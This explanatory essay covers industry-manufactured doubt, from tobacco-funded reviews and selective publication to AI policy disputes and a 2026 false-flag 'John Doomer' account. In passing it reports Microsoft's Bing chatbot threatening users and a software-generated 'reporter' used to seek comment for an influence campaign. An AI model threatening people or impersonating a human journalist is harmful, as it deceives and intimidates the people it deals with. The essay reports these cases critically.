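Industry-linked reviews were about seven times as likely as other reviews to find no harm (94 percent against 13 percent), which is a large difference. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were "88 times more likely" to do so, but 88 is the odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 94 percent means odds of about 16 to 1 and 13 percent means odds of about 1 to 7. Dividing the first by the second gives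 roughly 100. The published figure is a little lower because Barnes and Bero adjusted for differences such as the articles' quality and topic.

Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so most readers could not have taken the funding into account. The study cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. Either way, the effect on readers trying to learn about the risk would be much the same.

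### Misleading people with honest data

A sponsor can mislead people without faking any data, because honest studies of a real danger often fail to find it. Suppose people have headaches in half of all trials of a harmless product and in 60 percent of trials of a harmful one. Scientists test the harmful product in many small studies of ten trials each. The probability that a study finds exactly k headaches is

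P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of ten. Adding up the results for k from 0 to 5 gives 0.367. About 37 percent of honest studies will therefore find five headaches or fewer, which is no more than anyone would expect from a harmless product. The sponsor can simply publicise those studies and keep quiet about the rest.

Now take a reader who starts out thinking that the product is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and who revises that view correctly with each study. The correct method, Bayes' rule, is to multiply the odds of harm by how much likelier the result is if the product is harmful:

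(0.6 / 0.5)^k × (0.4 / 0.5)^(10 − k)

A study with five headaches multiplies the odds that the product is harmful by 0.82, one with four by 0.54 and one with three by 0.36. If scientists run 20 studies, about seven should fall in the range the sponsor likes. If four of these have five headaches, two have four and one has three, multiplying the seven numbers gives 0.047, so the reader ends up at 21 to 1 in favour of the product being harmless.

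| What the reader knows | Headaches found | Probability that the product is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies, with typical results | 120 in 200 trials | 98% |
| Only the seven studies the sponsor publicises | 31 in 70 trials | 5% |
| Those seven, and that each of the other 13 found six or more headaches | 31 in 70 trials, plus the count of hidden studies | 98% |

Every number the sponsor gave out was true and the reader's arithmetic was right, but the reader mistakenly treated the seven studies as a fair sample. The last row shows that the reader could have recovered almost everything by knowing how many studies the sponsor had left out and why, without seeing their exact results. Public registers that list every study before it starts exist partly for this reason.

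Weatherall and colleagues built a fuller version of this situation as a computer simulation. A group of scientists tests an option that works slightly more than half the time, without knowing whether its true rate is a little above half or a little below. Policymakers begin sceptical and hear directly from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist who passes on only the real results that fell below half. On average, a policymaker's belief in the truth changes each round like this:

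new belief = old belief × effect of the scientists × effect of the propagandist

The scientists' effect is always greater than 1 and the propagandist's is always less than 1, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99 percent sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

The propagandist did best when studies were small, the true effect was small and each policymaker listened to few scientists. With 100 trials per study in the headache example, only about 3 percent of studies would fail to show the danger, so the sponsor would have little to publicise. Adding more scientists could help the propagandist if policymakers did not listen to more of them, because a bigger field produces more results that are misleading by chance. A long scientific debate also helped the propagandist whenever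 the propagandist was winning.

The simulation also covered sponsors who run their own studies and publish selectively. They do best by making each study as small as they can get away with. In the extreme case, a company testing the headache product could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 400 or so in which nobody had a headache. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly show the harm. But Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results often works better than producing new ones, and is also cheaper and harder to discredit.

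A company can also fund good research on a convenient subject. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The companies could use that work to suggest that smoking was not to blame.

A 1986 dispute over a British study shows how this can happen outside a simulation. *The Times* of London reported the study under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" and wrote that it involved more than 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the estimate for lung cancer in non-smokers married to smokers came from only 47 patients. That estimate put the risk at about 1.1 times normal, but the margin of error ran from 0.5 to 2.4, so the data fit anything from half the normal risk to more than double. The industry's Tobacco Advisory Council quickly used the newspaper report.

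Lee (1986), in a letter also titled *Passive smoking*, objected that the 47 patients were only part of the evidence and that the study's conclusions were based on all the evidence available. In *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986), the two epidemiologists answered that they had criticised the press coverage and the industry's use of it, and had not discussed the details of the paper. Lee later wrote *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, which argued that passive smoking was not a hazard. Law (1993), reviewing the book, noted that it did not mention Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry.

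Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a reporter who tried to be fair by giving policymakers one result from each side every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the reporter had shared every result, and usually more slowly than if the reporter had picked two at random. Kennedy and Bero (1999) found that 62 percent of 272 newspaper and magazine articles on passive smoking research, published from 1981 to 1994, concluded that the science was controversial. By 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded that secondhand smoke caused disease.

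The simulation makes the historians' account more believable because it shows that a few well-chosen true results could have been enough. It can't show that this method actually worked. Smoking was already part of ordinary life, and tobacco companies gave generously to politicians, so regulation might have been slow anyway.

### What five industries had in common

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, looked for the same methods outside tobacco. They compared five campaigns that they had described in *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019):

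- the tobacco industry, on smoking
- the coal industry, on black lung disease among miners
- the sugar industry, on heart disease
- Syngenta, on its weedkiller atrazine
- the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, and scientists associated with it, on climate change

They chose these cases because other researchers had already documented them well and because they wanted a mix of single companies and whole industries. They avoided companies with lawsuits in progress. They started with tobacco, listing every deceptive method they could find in books, articles and legal records, then added to the list as they worked through the other four cases.

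Of the 28 tactics on the final list, five were common to all five groups. Each group attacked the design of studies that found harm, recruited respected people to speak for it, misrepresented data, described the science in exaggerated or absolute terms (such as "junk science"), and gained influence over government agencies or laws. Tobacco companies used 25 of the 28, but that count is high partly because the search began with them.

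Goldberg and Vandenberg think the five shared tactics are the most effective, but that doesn't follow, since companies might all copy a method that does little. They also picked five cases in which they already believed that someone had manufactured doubt, so the study doesn't measure how often honest companies do the same things. They acknowledge part of this problem, writing that some of the tactics have legitimate uses and that suppressing information should count for much more than, say, holding a one-sided conference.

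### Alarm about the cure

While they played down the danger of smoking, tobacco companies played up the danger of regulating it. Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, analysed 65 papers on how the industry had fought tobacco taxes and limits on marketing. Many of those papers drew on the internal documents. The industry's arguments added up to a story about a future in which the policy fails and everyone suffers:

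- Shops and farms lose jobs, and the government loses tax revenue.
- Smugglers and other criminals profit.
- The government faces expensive lawsuits and tramples on smokers' rights.
- Smoking goes up, because warnings on packets turn cigarettes into forbidden fruit.

Some of these warnings may have been reasonable. High taxes can encourage smuggling, for example. The pattern shows in the industry's uneven standards. It wanted something close to proof that smoking caused cancer, but readily predicted economic damage on much thinner evidence.

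Philip Morris also wanted other people to make the predictions. It wrote in a 1989 document that it would need to speak "in a variety of voices", sometimes as itself, sometimes as independent scientists or businesspeople, and sometimes as the smoker. Front groups such as the National Smokers Alliance supplied some of those voices.

Tobacco companies preferred to defeat a law, but if they couldn't, they tried to delay it, weaken it or prevent stronger laws later. In the 1980s and 1990s they promoted state laws that stopped towns and cities from passing their own strict tobacco rules. The present campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws is similar, but the similarity is weak evidence of bad faith, since a company can want uniform rules without hiding anything.

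Most of the 65 papers are about rich countries, and some cover events in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers revised the list of tactics in 2021 for poorer countries. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Tactics*, cigarette makers often have a better reputation where they employ many people or pay a lot of tax, so they concentrate on keeping that reputation there.

### Do health campaigners do the same?

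Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank that has received money from tobacco companies, thinks this whole line of research is close to worthless. In *The Corporate Playbook* (2025), he argues that the researchers never compare harmful industries with harmless ones or with campaigners, so they can't know whether the tactics are unique to any of these groups. He sees forming coalitions, commissioning research, briefing journalists and criticising opponents as normal parts of politics.

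Snowdon tests this on the campaign for England's 2007 ban on smoking in public places, using a list of six tactics that researchers had attributed to the tobacco industry. By its own staff's account, the health charity Action on Smoking and Health used five of them. It lobbied ministers, produced research quickly to answer political objections, built a coalition, worked with a law firm to threaten pubs with legal action by their employees, and tried to split the pub trade from the tobacco companies. Snowdon adds that the lists predict very little, because if industries always use the same tactics, those tactics can't explain why they win some fights and lose others.

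This is a good objection to much of the Policy Dystopia Model, and to the view that lobbying and coalition-building are evidence of wrongdoing, but it is much weaker against the evidence about manufactured doubt. Barnes and Bero had a comparison group, and the difference between 94 and 13 percent is hard to explain as normal politics. Snowdon also concedes the main point about tobacco, writing that the scandal was that executives suppressed unfavourable evidence and hid what they knew about the dangers of cigarettes. A health charity can lobby hard for a smoking ban without doing either.

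Campaigners can still mislead people with selected evidence, and Bero acknowledges that public health groups tend to stress harm. In the headache example, about 38 percent of ten-trial studies of a harmless product would find six or more headaches. A campaigner who publicised only those studies would deceive readers as effectively as the sponsor did. Industries usually have more money for this, but both should be judged by whether they have hidden results or paid for a conclusion. A list of ordinary political methods can't show whether they did either.

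### Doubt about superintelligence

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that companies could one day use doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) the way tobacco companies had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as avoiding regulation. The same statement can serve both purposes. Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right.

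Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism at the time. Some AI academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s and 1980s after grand predictions failed. A few technology executives with businesses to protect had also dismissed the danger. But nobody was running advertising campaigns on the subject, and most of the debate looked sincere.

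If companies did take up the tactic, Baum expected it to work unusually well:

- Many of the experts best able to judge the danger build the technology or work for companies that do. It is as though tobacco growers had been the main experts on cancer.
- Many computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was coming, so companies would not have to pay anyone to say so.
- Nobody can settle the question by experiment in advance, and testing a superintelligence could itself be dangerous.
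- Some of the companies run search engines and social networks, so they can influence what people read.

By 2026, little of the industry's known political spending had gone to disputing claims about superintelligence. The election ads often avoided AI, and the paid influencers talked about China. Changing the subject may be easier than arguing about extinction. Baum also foresaw that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible.

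In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. To illustrate the situation at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, they asked readers to imagine a major health policy conference with sessions on the harms of smoking, where tobacco companies had paid much of the bill and funded many of the speakers. They also found that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them, according to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

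These ties give companies a chance to influence research, and a professor who hopes for another grant may avoid some questions. But computer scientists move between universities and companies for many reasons, and some of the people who warn most loudly about AI have worked at the companies. Funding figures alone can't show whether industry money changes researchers' conclusions. A study like Barnes and Bero's, which sorted papers by funding and compared their conclusions, would be much better evidence.

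### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, argues that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. It calls for researchers to list the ways AI could cause harm and measure how much AI adds to each danger beyond what existing technology allows. Governments could then plan which policy would suit which circumstances. The paper also calls for more testing and incident reporting.

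The case for this position is that a government may guess wrong about a new technology, and so ban something useful or protect people against the wrong danger while the real one grows. Laws are also hard to repeal. Others made the same case that year, some with money at stake. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understood what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models.

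Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object to a high standard of proof because the available evidence is lopsided. Companies decide what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a full account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly spot a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, while subtler prejudice in its word choice is harder to detect. And a good record may mean little when the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

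Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what companies may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how companies do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report accidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence. They list 15 such measures and argue that the paperwork would be a small burden on companies compared with the possible harm.

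Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and several start-ups, and that the article did not disclose those ties. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own, but the note did not name the companies. Readers deserved to know, and one sentence would have been enough to tell them. But Casper and colleagues offer no evidence that any company paid for the article or shaped it, and their criticism does not extend to the other twelve authors.

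Casper and colleagues also compare a 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047 with statements by a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965 and a physicist who opposed action on climate change in 1990. All three ask for better evidence before the government acts, and they are hard to tell apart. The comparison shows that a request for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that the members of Congress were using it as one, because people use the same words when the evidence really is poor.

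The two groups are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard for highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues would delay some substantive rules. Bommasani was also a lead author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Newsom. It recommended more openness from developers, outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting accidents, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list.

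People still disagree about how to treat laws that fall between the two kinds. The House draft of June 2026 would require large AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, which is a process rule, and to address them, which could limit what they may release. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough for the second requirement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites both groups, proposes that the conference organise the experts' answer. If the Abdallas are right about who funds NeurIPS, many people would want to see its accounts before it does so.

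### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Scientists could count lung cancer cases, compare smokers with non-smokers, and repeat the comparison in other countries. By the mid-1950s, anyone who still doubted that smoking was linked to lung cancer had to explain away a growing number of results. The tobacco companies' own results also pointed to the link.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI cannot be based on past cases, so they depend on arguments about how future systems will behave. Well-informed people with no financial interest disagree enormously about these estimates. Sincere doubt is therefore common, and a professor who doubts the risk is much weaker evidence of an industry campaign than a professor of lung disease who doubted the harms of smoking would have been in 1980. A company can still benefit from sincere doubt by paying to spread a sceptic's views unchanged.

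The comparison works better for harms that researchers can measure repeatedly, such as discrimination by hiring software, the effect of chatbots on teenagers, or how much a model helps an amateur carry out a cyberattack. Studies of these harms can be small and their results can vary, so a company could publicise the reassuring ones, as the sponsor did in the headache example. AI companies also run many tests on their own models that nobody else sees, so a reader who learns that a model passed five safety tests would need to know how many others the company ran.

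The strongest evidence against the tobacco companies was proof that they privately believed what they publicly denied. No comparable documents have come out of an AI company. There may be none to find, but the public did not see most of the tobacco papers until more than forty years after the campaign began. For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on funding records and public statements, much as researchers who analyse the texts of climate groups do. These sources often show that a company benefits from doubt, but much less often that it created the doubt.

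## How amplifying weak arguments discredits strong ones

A company can mislead people without saying anything false by publicising only the reassuring studies. It can do the same with its critics' arguments. Every large movement includes people who argue badly, and a company that responds only to them can leave the public thinking that its critics have nothing better. If no real argument is weak enough, someone working for the company can write one and attribute it to a critic.

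### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company wants people to dismiss MIRI's argument that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. It has at least four options:

- It could claim that MIRI expects a chatbot to wake up and start hating people. MIRI expects no such thing, so this is a straw man.
- It could find someone who really does expect a chatbot to wake up and hate people, refute that person, and announce that the fear of extinction is baseless. This is a weak man.
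- It could pay to show that person's post to a million people. This is amplification.
- It could open an account in the name of an invented activist and write the post itself. This is a false flag.

The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished the weak man from the ordinary straw man in a 2006 paper, *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. Someone who uses a straw man misreports what an opponent said, while someone who uses a weak man reports it accurately but has picked an opponent who is easy to beat. Answering a bad argument is fine, and useful if many people believe it, but it's a mistake to conclude that the better arguments have failed too.

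| Act | What people wrongly believe | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | That the opponent made the claim | The opponent's own writings |
| Weak man | That the opponents have no better argument | The opponents' best-known writings, which the reply ignores |
| Paid amplification | That the claim is popular | Invoices, ad archives, instructions to contractors, or linked accounts that all share the same posts |
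| False flag | That the speaker holds the view | Payment or login records, or an admission |

A reader who has the opponent's writings can expose a straw man in a few minutes. A weak man takes longer to expose, because the quotations are accurate and people can disagree about which of the opponent's arguments are strongest. Paid amplification and false flags usually stay hidden until someone finds a payment, leaks a document or confesses.

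Most straw men and weak men do not come from influence operations. People commonly produce them in good faith, often because they have seen only the bad version of an argument.

### Inoculation

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire tested whether a mild attack on a belief could help people resist a strong one later, as a vaccine helps the body resist a virus. McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis chose beliefs that almost nobody had heard questioned, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read arguments in favour of a belief. Others read a few arguments against it, each followed by a rebuttal. Two days later the students read a strong attack on the belief, then rated how much they agreed with the belief on a 15-point scale.

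| What students read first | Strong attack two days later? | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 12.62 |
| Nothing | Yes | 6.64 |
| Arguments for the belief | Yes | 7.39 |
| Arguments against it, with rebuttals | Yes | 10.33 |

The attack lowered belief by about six points among people who had no preparation. Reading supportive arguments beforehand prevented only about an eighth of that drop, while reading counterarguments with rebuttals prevented about 60 percent of it.

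In a follow-up experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire found that the protection was almost as good when the strong attack used arguments the students had not seen before. This result would interest a company because it suggests that people who have watched someone rebut the story of the hateful robot may become harder to persuade with MIRI's argument, even though the rebuttal doesn't address that argument. McGuire's explanation was that a mild attack makes people realise that others might challenge their belief, so they start preparing a defence.

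It was unclear whether inoculation would work on disputed subjects, because few political beliefs are as secure as the belief in brushing teeth. It does work on them, but the effect is smaller. John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled dozens of experiments in 2010 and found that inoculated people resisted later attacks better than unprepared people, by a little under half a standard deviation.

Michael Burgoon, Michael Pfau and Thomas Birk applied the theory to corporate advertising in 1995. Oil companies and others had spent years buying ads that argued about public issues, though these ads seldom seemed to convert anyone. Using issue ads from Mobil, the researchers found that the main benefit was defensive. People who had read the ads moved less towards the other side when they later met an opposing argument, and the ads also helped protect the company's credibility. A campaign can therefore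 succeed even if opinion polls show no change while it is running.

Inoculation works just as well to protect a true belief, so whether it misleads people depends on which argument the person using it chooses to rebut. In a 2017 experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. That raised people's estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Also showing people a misleading petition, which claimed that thousands of scientists disagreed, wiped out nearly the whole gain. But a detailed warning about the petition beforehand preserved about two thirds of it.

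Inoculation is of limited use to AI companies for two reasons. First, it protects beliefs that people already have, and many Americans already distrust AI. Companies have more to protect where people have barely thought about a risk and vaguely assume that someone has it under control, which is probably how most people think about whether an AI model could escape its operators. Second, McGuire's students read a rebuttal with every weak argument. A company that spreads weak arguments without rebuttals isn't inoculating anyone, so if the tactic works, it must work in some other way.

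### When a weak argument lowers belief

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found in 2011 that hearing a weak argument for a claim often makes people less convinced of it. In one of their experiments, people who read a single weak reason to expect a public policy to succeed thought success less likely than people who read no reason. Yet when people judged the reason separately, they agreed that it counted in the policy's favour. In another experiment, weak evidence about the 2010 midterm elections made people less willing to bet on the outcome it supported. The researchers suggested that people concentrate on the reason in front of them, see that it is weak, and forget about the others.

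Samuel Barnett, Thomas Griffiths and Robert Hawkins proposed a different explanation in 2022. Someone trying to persuade you will normally use the best evidence available, so if that evidence is poor, there is probably nothing better. They tested this with a game in which a contestant tried to convince a judge that a set of sticks was long on average by revealing one stick of their choice. A stick only slightly longer than average should have helped the contestant a little, but participants who expected contestants to reveal their longest stick treated it as a sign that the rest were short, while other participants did not.

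Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how a false flag could exploit this. A voter thinks a danger from AI is equally likely to be serious or trivial. The voter assumes that campaigners find a strong argument for 80 percent of serious dangers and 20 percent of trivial ones, and that they always use a strong argument if they have one. On these assumptions, a campaigner is four times as likely to make a weak argument when the danger is trivial as when it is serious.

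| What the voter hears | Probability that the danger is serious |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| A campaigner's weak argument | 20% |
| The same weak argument, from someone the voter knows is working for an AI company | 50% |
| A campaigner's strong argument | 80% |

The fake campaigner has lowered the voter's confidence in the claim from 50 to 20 percent without arguing against it. The trick depends on the voter treating an anonymous account as a fair sample of campaigners' arguments, which a careful person wouldn't do. It also depends on the voter not having heard the strong argument, because people who know that a good argument exists learn very little from a stranger's bad one.

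Some evidence also suggests that the tactic can backfire. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for making university seniors pass a comprehensive exam. Students who thought the exam would affect them were less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three. Students who thought it was many years away were more persuaded by nine, whether the arguments were strong or weak, apparently because they counted the arguments without examining them. A person scrolling through a phone is more like the students with nothing at stake, so seeing many weak arguments about AI risk might add to their impression that AI is dangerous.

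In many experiments since the 1970s, people have rated statements as truer when they have seen them before. News coverage can also make a subject seem more important to people, as Iyengar and colleagues found with defence. A company that spends money publicising foolish fears about AI still gets people to think about AI's dangers, which it usually wants to avoid.

### Judging a cause by its worst supporters

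People may also reject a good argument because of who else is on the same side. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) that this is why people mind so much when someone attacks a foolish ally of theirs. The attack may be fair to the ally, but it lowers the reputation of everyone the public groups with them. If a newspaper runs ten stories about deranged people who fear AI, a computer scientist who has written a careful paper on the subject may have to start her interviews by explaining that she isn't one of them.

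Experiments on protest tactics support part of this claim. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) had people read about movements, including animal rights and anti-abortion groups, whose members used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as vandalism and blocking highways. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Some people became less sympathetic to animal rights after reading about vandalism, even though vandalism isn't evidence about whether animals suffer.

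In a 2022 study, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described movements with a moderate and a radical faction. When the radical faction used violence or destroyed property, support for the moderate faction rose because it looked reasonable by comparison. This seems to conflict with the idea that weak arguments discredit strong ones.

These results can both be right. Simpson and colleagues told people that the two factions were separate, so the moderates could benefit from the contrast, while Feinberg and colleagues described a single movement. A fake extremist will do more damage if the public doesn't distinguish between factions, and using one label, such as "doomer", for everybody who worries about AI makes the distinction harder to see. A well-known moderate group that publicly condemns the extremist might even benefit. None of these experiments covered AI, and they all measured opinion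 soon after people read a short text, so we can't infer from them how long the effects last.

### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

The clearest AI case came to light in June 2026. Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who had separately exposed the paid influencers and the Acutus news site, jointly investigated anonymous accounts on X. One account, "Doomers are dumb", ridiculed people who worry about AI. Another, "John Doomer" (@JonathanDoomer), appeared to belong to one of those people. Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI, the dark-money arm of Leading the Future.

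John Doomer's posts ranged from silly to menacing. According to Obsolete, which quotes the investigation at length, one post answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". That post appeared two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Another compared Altman to a caterpillar that kills insects and wears their body parts as armour. The account also called supporters of AI "assimilated", predicted an AI apocalypse within 12 months, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the ventilation in their data centres.

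People associated with Leading the Future had blamed this kind of language for attacks on Altman. The dates show that somebody was publishing violent rhetoric under an activist's name shortly before people in the same political network condemned activists for such rhetoric, but they do not connect the account to the attack.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes a wider network of anonymous accounts that also attacked named lawmakers and advocates. Some of the network's memes used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock industry critics.

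#### The admission

Build American AI soon admitted the connection, calling the accounts "parody meme accounts run by an outside vendor" in a statement quoted in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the June 5 edition of Transformer's weekly AI policy newsletter. Nobody now disputes that a contractor for an industry-funded group ran an account posing as an anti-AI activist. The evidence is much stronger than in the Acutus case, where Johnston had to infer a sponsor from a client list.

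It is less clear who knew. Leading the Future had also blamed a vendor over Acutus a few weeks earlier. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a spokesman for the super PAC said that Josh Vlasto and the group's other leader, Zac Moffat, make all its decisions on candidates, policy and operations. The Tech Oversight Project reports that Vlasto and Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, both shared material from the anonymous accounts. If so, both men had seen some of it, but people often share memes without knowing who made them.

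The admission came only days after a June 1 post in which OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future and said that groups advocating on AI should "not use tactics like astroturfing". Transformer reports that OpenAI employees had pressed the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. Lehane had told reporters that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

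#### Was it parody?

The claim of parody fits some of the posts. Hardly anyone would take the dryer lint seriously, and "John Doomer" is an unlikely name for a sincere activist, since "doomer" is mostly an insult. Political parody accounts are common on X, and many are unfair to their targets.

The claim of parody is less convincing for the rifle post, because real extremists post pictures like it. Parody depends on readers recognising it, and a stranger who saw only that post would have had little to go on. The writers could have solved the problem by labelling the account as a parody paid for by Build American AI. Readers would then have known that an industry group was making fun of its opponents, which is open advocacy. Because the sponsor was hidden, the account was an influence operation even if everyone involved thought it was a joke.

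The posts alone don't show whether anyone meant them to discredit AI safety groups. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page urging politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, describes the account as an alleged attempt to "frame activists and call for political violence". That is plausible, but a contractor paid to produce memes might have written similar posts without that aim.

PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an emailed request for comment that the group, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, received in February from "Michael Chen", the Acutus reporter who turned out to be software. The request was for an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". One vendor for Leading the Future's network used a site that was preparing a story about radical activists, while a vendor for its sister group was impersonating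 such an activist. This could be a coincidence, and PauseAI has an obvious interest in suggesting otherwise.

#### Who saw it?

The accounts probably reached very few people who weren't already involved in the argument. The Tech Oversight Project says that people affiliated with Leading the Future did almost all of the sharing. The group meant this as a criticism, but the finding also implies that the accounts failed to attract a wider public. According to Obsolete, Johnston had separately found sexualised bot accounts boosting posts from groups that Leading the Future backed, and that engagement did not come from voters who could be persuaded.

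When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation message got more than 100 million views on X within a day. Obsolete argues that no astroturfing campaign could get that much attention, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image.

The John Doomer account became much more useful to the super PAC's opponents after it was exposed. QuitGPT lists the account among its reasons for rejecting the super PAC's money and says that more than 50 grassroots organisations have joined its coalition. A 2007 experiment by Pfau and three colleagues suggests that exposure usually causes this kind of backlash. Front-group campaigns moved opinion in the sponsor's direction while people did not know who was behind them, but turned people against the sponsor once they found out. The John Doomer case shows that an industry-funded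 group's contractor used a false-flag account, but gives no reason to think that the account changed anybody's mind about AI risk.

### A thin record in older industries

There are few documented cases of companies planting bad arguments among their critics, and far more of companies manufacturing doubt. The tobacco papers contain detailed plans for recruiting scientists and shaping reviews, but no evidence on that scale has emerged of false flags in any industry.

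The nearest modern example is a plan that probably never went ahead. In 2010, the security contractors HBGary Federal, Palantir and Berico Technologies prepared proposals for a law firm, hoping it would hire them on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. One idea was to forge a document that seemed to damage the Chamber, let the union-backed group US Chamber Watch get hold of it, and then prove it was false. The group would have looked careless or dishonest, and the public might also have doubted its genuine findings. Hackers published the contractors' emails in 2011. The Chamber said it had known nothing about the proposals.

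In the 1930s, some of the spies American employers hired to join trade unions urged workers towards violence, which could turn the public and the police against a strike. Most of the spies informed on organisers instead. A Senate committee led by Robert La Follette found that companies had hired thousands of these spies, and that General Motors alone had paid detective agencies almost $1 million in about two and a half years.

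The Heartland Institute, an American think tank that had received money from ExxonMobil, openly tried guilt by association. In May 2012 it put up a billboard near Chicago with a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Kaczynski's opinion has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. The institute took the billboard down within about a day, after its allies objected, and several corporate donors withdrew their support.

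Government influence operations are better documented than corporate ones. Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts, posed as both Black activists and Texan nationalists. Two of its Facebook pages promoted opposing rallies at the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Gregory Eady and colleagues later examined the agency's activity on Twitter. They found that 1 percent of the users they studied accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to its posts, and found no link between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes. The agency had hundreds of staff, so a contractor with a few meme accounts probably had even less effect.

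There could be few documented false flags because they are rare or because companies hide them well. Companies also have little need to plant bad arguments, since their critics will usually make some on their own.

### Weak arguments that spread unaided

In another 2014 essay, *The Toxoplasma of Rage*, Alexander asked why the worst examples of a cause so often become the most famous. The animal rights group PETA is much better known than Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets and offends hardly anyone. When Detroit was cutting off water to people who couldn't pay their bills, PETA offered to pay for families who would go vegan for a month. Many people found this disgusting and said so, which gave PETA more publicity than leaflets would have.

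Alexander's explanation is that people talk about what they disagree on. If a campaigner makes a point that everybody accepts, there is nothing more to say. If the point is outrageous, opponents share it to show how bad the other side is, and supporters then defend it to show their loyalty. Doubtful cases are the most useful for this, because defending an obviously good one proves nothing about loyalty. Each side's anger gives the other something new to be angry about. Alexander compared this to Toxoplasma, a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and rodents, and thought that some ideas spread between political enemies in much the same way, without anybody having to plan it.

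Research on social media fits this account fairly well. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. With each additional word that referred to the opposing political side, the odds that someone would share the post rose by 67 percent. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's ranking system showed people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking system showed more angry posts and more hostility towards the other side, although users did not prefer the political posts it chose. But these studies measured anger and hostility, and an angry post can contain a good argument.

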